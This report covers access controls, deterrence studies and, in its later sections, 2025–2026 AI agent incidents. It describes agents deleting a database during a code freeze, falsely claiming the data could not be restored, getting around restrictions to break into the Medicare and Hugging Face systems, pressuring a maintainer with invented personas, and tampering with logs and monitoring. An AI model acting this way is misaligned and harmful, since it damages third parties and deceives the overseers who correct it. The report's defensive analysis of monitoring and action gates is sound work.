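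Hospitals do this because they cannot predict who will need which record. Patients move between departments and their diagnoses change. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that strict rules suit such unpredictable work poorly, and that in a crisis the availability of information comes before privacy. Hystad's Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), repeats Røstad's point that health care allows access when in doubt, whereas other safety-critical systems, such as railway signalling, refuse it, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

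Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a Norwegian hospital system and concluded that staff used exception-based access too often and too widely for it to be exceptional. According to a later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, staff had used it to open about half of 100,000 patient records, and about 45% of users had done so.

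Very little of this was emergency access. Hystad gives Røstad's counts for one month at eight hospitals, where staff had two ways around the rules. They used the emergency override 67 times. They used the other, a general exception for legitimate work that the rules did not cover, 54,096 times, or for 17% of all record openings. The argument from emergencies is strong, but it applies to only a tiny part of this use. The rest suggests that the ordinary rules routinely blocked legitimate work and that staff had a standard way around them.

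Loosening the rules would have solved only part of the problem. In one survey that Hystad cites, 26.5% of 395 Norwegian health workers had been unable to do a task because they lacked access. In another, however, 51.9% of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital agreed at least slightly that they could open the records of patients they were not responsible for.

### Whether anyone reads the log

The review that follows breaking the glass is supposed to protect privacy. Rostad and Edsberg thought this review was infeasible at the hospital they studied, because the log was enormous and most of the reasons in it were preset or uninformative. American hospitals had the same trouble. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that one system at the University of Michigan generated over 4 million log entries in a week. At one second per entry, reading them would take 28 people a full working week.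 Hospitals commonly looked at the log only after a complaint, or to check access to famous patients' records.

Some staff do misuse their access. Of the 395 workers in the first Norwegian survey, 17.6% admitted reading a record at least once without a professional reason, as did 13.6% of the Oslo group. Oslo University Hospital then tried software that scored each access by how unusual it was. Out of about 7.3 million look-ups, 150 scored especially high, and managers followed up 29. The surveys asked whether staff had ever done this, so their results are not directly comparable with the pilot's, but the pilot probably missed a good deal of snooping.

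*Explanation-Based Auditing* suggests that software first find an innocent explanation for as many accesses as it can, and that people then examine only the rest. Cloudflare later did much the same with its certificate alerts.

Automated review can be fast. In the first seven months of 2018, a monitoring system at a large American medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened a patient's record without permission and were not on that patient's care team, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*. As part of a study, 219 of them received a warning by email the same night.

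Patients can also help review access logs, since they know who has treated them. Norwegians can look up online who has read their records, according to Helse Stavanger's *Your rights regarding the sharing of health information*. Some former patients of Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, found unfamiliar names in their logs, with "research" listed as the reason for access. Universitas' *Rikshospitalet Uses Patient Data for Research Without Consent* reports that researchers had included over a thousand patients in studies without their consent. The log gave these patients grounds to complain, but only after strangers had read their records.

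Logging can also deter staff from opening records they are entitled to read, which has the same effect on the patient as a false block. In the two Norwegian surveys, 5.1% and 14.7% of staff said that knowing about the log had kept them from reading something they should have read.

*An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an emergency override opens only the records relevant to the emergency. This would limit what a snooping employee could see, but the software has to infer what the emergency is, and a wrong inference could hide records the doctor needs.

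### Weighing a false block against a wrongly allowed action

The hypothetical payment company's block was worth having if it prevented more harm than its false blocks caused. The same test works for a single action, counting only the harm that remains after people have put right what they can. Blocking is better than allowing and recording if

chance the action is wrong × lasting harm if it goes ahead > chance it is right × lasting harm if the system stops it

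Suppose that one in a hundred uses of emergency access to patient records is really snooping. Blocking emergency access would make sense only if an act of snooping did more than 99 times as much harm as locking a doctor out of a record they need in an emergency. Snooping is hard to undo, because a colleague can't be made to forget a diagnosis. But a doctor who doesn't know about an allergy may kill the patient, so allowing access is clearly right, even if the review process is poor.

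| Action | Harm of a false block | Harm of wrongly allowing it | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a record in an emergency | Possibly death | Permanent loss of privacy | Allow, log and review |
| Opening a record for routine work | Usually a wait or a phone call | Permanent loss of privacy | Block, with better rules about who needs access |
| Giving a drug that once caused a life-threatening reaction | A short delay, if another drug will do | Possibly death within minutes | Block, with quick release by a second person |
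| Selling a $444 billion basket of shares | A few minutes' delay | Large losses that nobody can reverse | Block |

Warfarin and the antibiotic are a harder case. The Philadelphia block stopped about 85 extra orders and caused four known delays, or about one for every 21 of those orders. Assuming a serious bleed is ten times as bad as one of those delays, the block did more good than harm if more than about one in 210 of the stopped orders would have led to a serious bleed. The trial did not measure that share. The review board's caution is understandable, since it could see the delays but not any bleeds the block prevented. However, it may have ended a control that was helping patients on balance.

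The harm of a false block also depends on how long it lasts. The worst delays in Philadelphia lasted three days, and one patient never got the drug. Software could alert a pharmacist whenever a blocked order had gone an hour without a decision, so that someone would release it or choose another drug. Strom's trial did not test a block combined with such an alert, which might have kept most of the block's effect while cutting the delays from days to hours.

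## When being recorded changes behaviour: road audits in Indonesia and police cameras in Washington

Some Norwegian hospital staff left patient records unopened because they knew the software logged who read them. Here logging deterred proper work, but it can also deter harm. People who expect to be caught and punished may not do the harmful thing at all, in which case a detective control has worked as a preventive one. Two large experiments tested this kind of deterrence. Audits reduced theft from village road projects in Indonesia, but body cameras had no measurable effect on police in Washington, DC.

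### The arithmetic of getting caught

The standard theory comes from the economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. The number of offences then depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment, and other things such as what people can earn legally. For someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk, the calculation is simple:

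expected gain = gain from the offence − probability of punishment × cost of the punishment

If an official can steal $1,000 and the punishment would cost $5,000, stealing pays if the probability of punishment is below 20%. A theft is punished only if it is recorded, an auditor reads the record, and the theft is proved and penalised. Suppose every theft is recorded, an auditor reads one record in four and can prove half the thefts in those records, and every proven theft is punished. The probability of punishment is then 12.5%, so stealing still pays. Better logging would not help, because every theft is already recorded.

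People with experience of the courts tend to think that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and Becker cites two studies of serious crime in the United States that usually found the same. Becker explains this by suggesting that offenders like taking risks. If they cared only about probability multiplied by punishment, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few and punish them harshly, because catching more requires spending on police and courts, while a fine costs society almost nothing, since someone else receives the money. Whatever the reason certainty deters more, an organisation that threatens harsh penalties for misuse but seldom reads its logs has probably chosen the weaker deterrent.

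### Punishing misuse instead of preventing access

In *Usable Security*, the Microsoft computer scientist Lampson (2009) argues that security in the physical world depends mainly on deterrence. A burglar could get through most front doors, but the chance of jail, though small, makes burglary not worthwhile. In *Retroactive Security*, Lampson (2013) calls access control a failure and proposes to deal with most breaches afterwards, by punishing offenders and undoing the damage. He would keep access control but make it coarser, so that it is more reliable and gets in people's way less.

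Lampson's example of undoing damage is the financial system, where almost any transaction can be reversed. But Knight and Citigroup could not reverse their share trades, and nobody can reverse a fatal crash. Deterrence also requires finding the offender, which is hard on the internet. Lampson therefore proposes that a computer holding anything important should accept risky material only from senders who can be punished. Lampson acknowledges that this is itself a form of access control.

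In *Information Accountability* (2008), Weitzner and colleagues make a similar argument about personal data. They describe a mother, Alice, who reads about her child's chronic illness online and then fails to get a job. She suspects that a background check flagged her as likely to bring high health costs. Weitzner and colleagues blame the employer for using the information, whereas under a policy of secrecy, the blame would fall on the bookshop or chat room that let it out. They point out that Alice may want other parents to know about her interest in the illness.

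Weitzner and colleagues take the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as their model. Credit bureaus may collect and analyse a great deal of data, but the law restricts how anyone may use the results. A lender or employer that turns someone down has to identify the data behind the decision. The person can see the data and demand corrections, and violations carry heavy penalties. Weitzner and colleagues call this law a success, but they don't say how often companies break it.

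They also accept that making misuse visible does not guarantee good behaviour. Their proposed systems would log how people use data, state the rules in a form that software can read, and include tools for checking each use against the rules. Somebody still has to run the check and impose the penalty. If an employer did its own web search and kept quiet about it, Alice could only suspect that it had.

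### Digging up roads to measure theft

These arguments assume that people behave better when they expect to be checked. Olken (2007) tested this in *Monitoring Corruption*, a study of 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java. Each village had just won a government grant, typically about $8,800, mostly for surfacing a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected village team bought the materials and hired the workers.

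Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. Olken randomly chose areas where they would check every project. Before construction began, 283 villages learned that auditors would definitely come and would present their findings at a public village meeting. The other 325 kept the usual 4% chance of an audit.

Officials who steal do not report it, so Olken needed an independent estimate of what each road had cost:

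1. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, at random points in the road. They measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel and scaled the amounts up to the whole road.
2. Surveyors collected three to five independent prices for each material, and Olken used the middle one.
3. Workers told the surveyors what they had earned and which jobs villagers had done for free. Officials sometimes billed the project for unpaid work and kept the money.
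4. Olken's team built four 60-metre test roads with known quantities of material, to find out how much goes missing through ordinary handling. Olken then allowed for that loss.

The missing share is the difference between the logarithms of the two totals:

missing share = ln(spending the village reported) − ln(spending the engineers estimated)

A village that reported spending $8,000 on a road worth $6,300 would have a missing share of about 24%, the average across the study.

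In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of spending on the roads was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. When smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls are included, the audits reduced the missing share by about nine percentage points. The estimates are somewhat imprecise, and one version of the analysis gives a fall of only 4.8 points for the roads alone. Olken's overall estimate is a reduction of about eight points, or roughly 30% of the original level.

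The timing suggests that the threat of an audit caused the fall, since the engineers finished measuring before the final audits. Auditors had visited one village in each area during construction to prove that the threat was real, but theft was no lower in those villages than in the villages still waiting for their audit.

### Why a fifth of the money still went missing

Even a certain audit did not guarantee punishment. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. For example, half the villages had not kept the spending ledger properly, and 17% lacked receipts. A missing receipt is suspicious, but it does not prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

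Officials had more reason to fear their neighbours, who would hear the findings and could vote them out. Olken estimates that audits reduced the missing share to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years.

Some officials may also have switched to a form of corruption that the auditors didn't look for. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site, but not whether the workers were related to the people in charge. In audited villages, relatives of local government officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head 14 points more likely. On average, 30% of households had someone working on the project. Olken finds some evidence of favouritism, including that officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, though officials facing an audit might have hired relatives because they trusted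 them to work hard.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and some also got anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages, perhaps because workers had a personal interest in getting paid, whereas the whole village shared the loss when a road got too little gravel.

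*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a later paper, finds that villagers' monitoring had a large effect where no audit was planned and no effect where one was. If so, villagers may have left the monitoring to the auditors. An organisation that adds a second detective control may therefore gain less than it expects.

### Cameras on half of Washington's patrol officers

Many people hoped that body cameras would restrain police officers in the same way. A 2012 experiment in Rialto, California, suggested that they did, according to Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations*. In a later and much larger trial in Washington, described in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them, and followed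 them for at least seven months.

The main analysis covers the 1,922 officers in the city's seven police districts. The ranges in the table are calculated from the standard errors that Yokum and colleagues report.

| Outcome per 1,000 officers per year | Estimated effect of cameras | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | 74 more | 97 fewer to 245 more |
| Civilian complaints | 57 more | 23 fewer to 137 more |
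| Arrests for disorderly conduct | 128 fewer | 671 fewer to 415 more |

All three ranges include zero. The cameras also had no significant effect on the other police activities and court outcomes in the study.

The officers did use their cameras. Those assigned one uploaded about 665 videos a year on average, compared with 14 for the others. Yokum and colleagues consider several other explanations:

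- Officers without cameras may have behaved better around colleagues who had them, since about a third of calls involved both groups. But force and complaints did not change noticeably in either group when the cameras arrived.
- Bystanders' phones and security cameras may already have had whatever effect recording can have. But the body cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer people are filming.
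- Washington may be unusual. The seven districts differ a lot from one another, however, and none showed a significant effect.
- Officers and civilians may simply forget about the camera or get used to it.

Yokum and colleagues do not discuss how much of the footage anyone watched. At 11 minutes per video, each officer recorded about 120 hours a year, and all the officers assigned cameras together recorded roughly 145,000 hours. Watching it all would take more than 70 people working full time.

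The Metropolitan Police Department's order on cameras, *Body-Worn Camera Program*, requires watch commanders to review footage before their shift ends if they receive an allegation of serious misconduct. Footage of an incident that nobody complained about could easily go unwatched. According to the D.C. Office of Police Complaints, the city's Police Complaints Board issued a report in September 2023 on using random reviews and software analysis to reduce the use of force. The board evidently thought the department could make better use of its footage.

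### A record compared with a reader

| | Indonesian road audits | Washington cameras |
|---|---|---|
| What the experiment changed | The chance that auditors would check | Whether a camera recorded |
| Who examined the record | Government auditors from outside the village | Supervisors or investigators |
| How likely that was | 4% in one group, 100% in the other | No overall figure, but required after serious allegations |
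| What could follow | Public embarrassment, lost votes, rarely prosecution | Internal or criminal investigation |
| Effect | About 8 points less spending missing | None detected |

All the Indonesian villages had to account for their spending, whether or not they expected an audit. Olken kept this requirement the same and changed the chance that someone would check the records. In Washington, the researchers added a new record, police camera footage, without promising that anyone would watch it. The operator of Uber's test car in Tempe was also filmed, and managers rarely watched the video.

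Review is only one difference between the experiments, though. A village team has months to decide whether to steal and may well weigh the risk roughly as Becker describes, while a police officer may decide to use force in seconds. Some force is also lawful, so a camera need not reduce it. The figures on force came from the officers' own reports, whereas Olken's engineers measured the roads directly.

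### What happened when someone watched the footage

Police supervisors in Phoenix routinely review one randomly chosen video per officer each week, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes. If Phoenix officers record as often as those in Washington, each video has about an 8% chance of selection, much closer to the 4% chance of an audit that Indonesian villages usually faced than to 100%. In a randomised trial in Phoenix, incidents in which officers switched on their cameras drew fewer complaints but more often involved force.

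More recent trials use software that can review all the footage. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a six-month trial at two Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande. Officers were randomly assigned to carry on as usual or to have their footage analysed by Truleo, a commercial program that rates how professionally they treat people. Officers whose footage was analysed earned more top ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. The result for the two departments combined was weaker and depended on how the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes.

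*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) found clearer effects in randomised trials at two large US agencies. Substandard conduct fell in a department that was under a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform. In the other agency, highly professional conduct became more common. The Denver Post (2024) reported that an early summary of what appear to be the same trials put that rise at 82%. The newspaper also reported that profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 57% among 220 officers in Aurora, Colorado. Aurora had let its $250,000 contract with Truleo lapse before the results came out.

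These trials support the idea that review matters more than recording, but they have a weakness that Olken's study avoided. In Arizona, some of the results came from the same program that rated the officers. Officers can learn its rules, such as the points it gives for an explanation of more than 25 words, and some told researchers that they were deliberately acting to raise their scores (Michigan Public, 2024). A driver may still be better off hearing why an officer wants to search the car, whatever the officer's motive. But scores could rise without any improvement in conduct the program does not measure, much as Indonesian officials may have turned to hiring relatives.

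The improvement may have come from feedback rather than fear of punishment. Truleo's chief executive says that officers rewatch their own footage like athletes after a game.

### Who can be deterred when software decides

Knight's router could not have held back for fear that someone would read its logs. Deterrence can work only on the people who build, approve and run a system, and on the firms and agencies that employ them. A firm that cares only about money will pay for an extra safeguard if

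cost of the safeguard < reduction in the chance of harm × (the firm's own loss + probability of punishment × penalty)

A log can raise the probability of punishment, but only if somebody independent is likely to examine it and can tell who was responsible. Australia's Robodebt officials withheld critical legal advice from the Ombudsman and avoided court rulings, which made it less likely that anyone independent would examine the scheme or identify who was responsible. To change behaviour, the penalty also has to fall on the people making the decision. Taxpayers are funding the Robodebt settlements, and the corruption findings against two former officials came about a decade after the scheme began.

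The size of the penalty also matters. Citigroup's fines came to £61.7 million, far more than a limit on basket size is likely to cost. But a company can't pay more than it has, so a small firm running a dangerous system may have little to fear from a very large claim. This is one argument for regulating in advance. And if inspectors look at only one measure of harm, firms may improve that measure and neglect the others.

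None of this helps with a failure the operator did not foresee. Knight's own trading loss was a larger and more certain penalty than most regulators could threaten. The firm therefore had a strong reason to prevent the error, but nobody there expected the old code to start trading.

A hypothetical firm runs a system with a 1 in 20 chance each year of causing $100 million of harm, and the firm would certainly have to pay for all of it. The expected cost is $5 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $1 million is worth buying. But if the firm believes the chance is 1 in 1,000, it expects to pay only $100,000 a year and turns the safeguard down. With that belief, it would buy the safeguard only if the penalty exceeded $1 billion.

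Regulators can still punish carelessness that makes surprises more likely. Even without predicting Knight's exact failure, someone could have seen that a second person should check each software installation. Procedural checks can be informative. In Indonesia, the share of money missing was 5.5 percentage points lower in villages that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' administrative checklist. An outside reviewer might also have questioned Knight's favourable assessment of its own controls. A hard block on the router's total position would not have required anyone to foresee the cause.

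## AI agent incidents in 2025 and 2026: from the first harmful act to the stop

Fear of punishment will probably not hold back an AI agent that has started doing harm, so the outcome depends on a block or on somebody stopping it in time. Public statements about four incidents give enough dates to measure how long people took:

- In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build software by describing what they want, deleted a customer's database.
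- In June 2026, an agent run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.
- In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- Later that month, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that assesses advanced AI, tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

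| | Replit | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | UK test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful act | By 18 July 2025 | 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) | 11 July 2026, inside Hugging Face | 25 July 2026 |
| First record | The user's chat with the agent | OpenAI's records of the test | Both companies' logs | AISI's records of the test |
| First human notice | The user, by 18 July | OpenAI, by 12 August | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | AISI, 28 July |
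| Stop | None, as the deletion was complete | None reported | Last known action in Hugging Face's systems on 13 July, test stopped from 19 July | Within an hour of the alert |
| Notice to those affected | The user found out directly | 10 September | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July | AISI told GitHub before publishing on 4 August |
| What people could undo | The deletion | The flaw, but not the access | Stolen passwords and damaged servers, but not the copying | Most traces, and the project never accepted the code |

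In all four cases, somebody's system recorded the agent's actions from the start, so better logging would have changed little.

### A code freeze that froze nothing

Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit's agent and had declared a code freeze, which bars changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

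The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, because the agent could still delete the database. An alert would not have helped, since a deletion can finish before anyone reads the alert. The missing control was a hard block, such as withdrawing the agent's access to the live database or putting an action gate in front of it. The usual objection, that blocks also stop legitimate actions, is weak here because no change to the live system is legitimate during a freeze.

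The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, this was false, and the agent had also produced fake data and fabricated test results. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature that reverses database changes. Lemkin might have accepted the loss as permanent if he had believed the agent, but Vanlightly recounts that he tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

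Tom's Hardware quotes a later message in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and run commands without permission. The message is poor evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because the agent had just been wrong about the rollback. The agent's access to the live database is a better place to look for the cause.

### Twelve weeks before Australia heard

In an internal test without the usual safeguards of its public models, OpenAI set an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the Medicare portal blocked the agent's access to some information, the agent got around the restrictions and reached internal file names and non-public statistics. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

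In November, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the delays:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's security team documenting it | Up to 54 days |
| From the documentation to an email to Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| From the email to someone at Services Australia reading it | 35½ hours |
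| From the reading to confirmation of the flaw | 4 days, including a weekend |

OpenAI emailed a Services Australia mailbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, whose office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email, called this way of notifying the government unacceptable. But almost all of the time between the breach and Services Australia reading the email passed before OpenAI sent it, and reading it at once would have shortened that time by less than 2%.

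No one has reported stopping the agent, which presumably finished its task or gave up. The delay mattered because anyone else who found the flaw could still use it, including for at least 29 days after OpenAI knew. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon conceded it is better to warn people with partial information.

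That seems right for a flaw in someone else's system. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within about two working days of starting to check, and checking a mistaken warning would have taken about as much effort. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for reporting some serious ones.

The Australian government did not detect the intrusion. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, and repeated refusals can indicate an attack, but there is no report that they triggered an alert. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

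OpenAI found the incident by searching records of billions of test and training runs. By the time of the inquiry, it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to have AI models review about 50 petabytes of data for similar cases, Information Age reports. OpenAI had kept the evidence but had not reviewed it closely enough to notice the break-in when it happened.

### Three early warnings at OpenAI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were supposed to be demonstrating their hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 practice tasks. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Many agents looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and used passwords and access keys they found online to reach Hugging Face's live servers.

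OpenAI had at least three chances to notice the problem earlier:

1. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared software server and getting onto the internet without permission.
2. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the same server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
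3. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They replaced the server and closed the flaws they knew about. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent had reached the internet through the new server. Three days later, agents were running commands inside Hugging Face.

On 27 June, OpenAI had a record, an alert and a largely correct interpretation, but it made a poor decision about how to respond. The on-call staff may not have been very surprised that agents behaved like hackers in a hacking test. On 5 July, they did act, but they repaired the server without dealing with the agents' behaviour. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood why the messages between agents mattered. Similarly, after its 2011 error, Knight Capital had fixed one system without asking whether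 others could fail in the same way.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because the July break-in used a different flaw, which was still there after the rebuild. A pause would have helped if OpenAI had kept the tests stopped until it understood why the agents were looking for a way out.

### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company credits the detection to software that uses AI models to separate real warning signs from everyday noise. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, most of which had achieved nothing.

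Kaspersky's more critical *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* maintains that Hugging Face's defences blocked many attempts over several days without anyone responding. Kaspersky sells security products and did not run the investigation, but its account is consistent with one of Hugging Face's repairs. The agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. An attacker that can retry thousands of times may get through eventually, so blocking attempts without monitoring them may only delay a breach.

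When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards wrongly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to a model they ran on their own computers and finished in hours what they say would usually take days.

The company replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the damaged servers, but it could not undo the copying, which included four private code repositories. The only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to the hacking tasks, stored in five datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed its models had also broken into four customer accounts on four other companies' services.

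On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI discovered its role only because agents went on to attack its own systems. OpenAI gives these times for Sunday 19 July:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity on the shared server |
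| 14:43 | Agents have obtained 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents control the machine on which the server runs |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | Agents solve the hacking task |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the test |

The agents finished the task three minutes before anyone began trying to stop them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the incident publicly the day after that. It did not act as quickly after discovering the Medicare breach in August.

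OpenAI has since begun paging staff at any hour for its most severe alerts, and it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule would probably have changed the decision on 27 June as well, since responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. A mistaken pause wastes some computing time and delays a test, which is minor compared with a break-in at another company.

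The rule still relies on people following it. OpenAI says it is also working on software that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond. Inattention would then end the test, just as it led Citigroup's trading system to suspend orders.

OpenAI also has monitoring software that reads the reasoning its models write out as they work. The company says the current version would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it was easier to show after the break-in, when OpenAI knew what to look for.

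Much of this account depends on information from OpenAI. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. Their independent review (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mostly covered 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, so nobody outside the company has published a comparable check of the times in the table.

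### An hour in the UK

AISI responded much faster. In July 2026, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the models' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions beyond the test's scope across 10 of the runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review software. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

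On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the proposed code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines.

Detection limited the harm here because each step after the alert worked. The signal was hard to mistake for normal activity, and the people who looked at it understood the test and could shut it down. The agents took the 19 actions over about three days, or one every four hours on average, so an hour's delay left little time for more. If the response had taken as long as OpenAI's did on 19 July, the agents might have taken one or two more actions, and a weekend's delay could have allowed a dozen.

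However, the hour does not include the time before the alert. The first action was on 25 July, up to three days earlier. AISI acknowledges that its general security monitoring detected the traffic after the fact and that it had no system for monitoring the test as it ran. AISI was also somewhat lucky. The restrictions on GitHub failed to stop the agent, but it used the suspicious network to get around them, which made it easier to notice.

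A human maintainer, not AISI's monitoring, kept the malicious code out of the project by refusing it. Outside code normally enters such a project only after a maintainer approves it, so the agent's most dangerous action was already on hold when AISI found out. Without that preventive control, AISI's quick response could have come days too late. AISI says that in several cases the margin between success and failure was narrow, and that the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

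AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a test, and it will require a reason for giving agents internet access.

### How typical these incidents are

The agent misbehaved in ten of 122 runs, or about 8%, which would be an alarming rate in everyday use. But AISI had removed safeguards, and mistakes in the instructions sometimes made the task appear impossible within the rules. In other runs, the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

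The Medicare and Hugging Face incidents also happened in tests with reduced safeguards. When OpenAI later ran the hacking tasks with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its public products, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in preliminary experiments. But instructions are only part of a safeguard, as Lemkin's code freeze illustrates. Replit's agent was a commercial product, and it did its damage without hacking.

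The published cases are also a skewed sample, like the trading errors, and they exclude any intrusion that nobody noticed. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents, but few of those incidents have a public timeline. The four delays here therefore can't establish a typical response time. They are more useful for finding the step that failed.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

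An AI agent with broad access may be able to tamper with its log, much as a human fraudster may falsify accounts. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. On 19 July, agents had already obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool, though the company does not report that they used the credentials to interfere with the tool.

In the UK test, when someone publicly questioned the agent's proposed code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. AISI could still establish what had happened because it had its own records of the run. During the hacking tests, OpenAI's models also tried to erase or alter their message logs to hide their cheating from the automated graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read.

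A system should therefore not control the log of its own actions. An agent can send entries to a separate computer, but it should have no password that lets it change or delete them or switch off the monitoring. The monitoring should also raise an alert when entries stop arriving, since a gap could mean either that the agent is idle or that someone has disabled the log. Separation matters for ordinary faults too, such as the Citigroup bug that disabled both a control and that control's alert.

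An agent's own account of events needs checking against something it cannot edit. Lemkin did this by trying the rollback. Investigators of the Uber crash checked the operator's story against video from inside the car and her phone's streaming records.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack partly from logs within the agents' reach, which it recovered from an outside machine that the agents had taken over and used as a base. It could compare these logs with its own platform's records, but it would have had much less evidence if the agents had wiped the machine.

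## Checking an AI agent's action before it runs

A log that an agent cannot alter is good evidence, but it would not have stopped Replit's agent from deleting a customer's database. An action gate checks each command, message or payment before it reaches the agent's tools, so it might have prevented the deletion. In 2026, researchers and companies published measurements of what these gates stop, what they wrongly block and how much they slow an agent down.

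### How a gate decides

A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to look after its servers. An engineer asks the agent to free up disk space, and the agent proposes to delete the production database, which holds the shop's live orders. The gate handles the proposal in six steps:

1. Intercept: the command goes to the gate instead of the database. Only the gate has the database password, so the agent has no other route.
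2. Identify: the gate looks up which agent is asking, and for whom. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that an agent at the end of a chain of delegation should have only the powers that everyone in the chain has.
3. Check permission: the engineer and the agent are both allowed to delete databases, because the agent sometimes clears out old test data.
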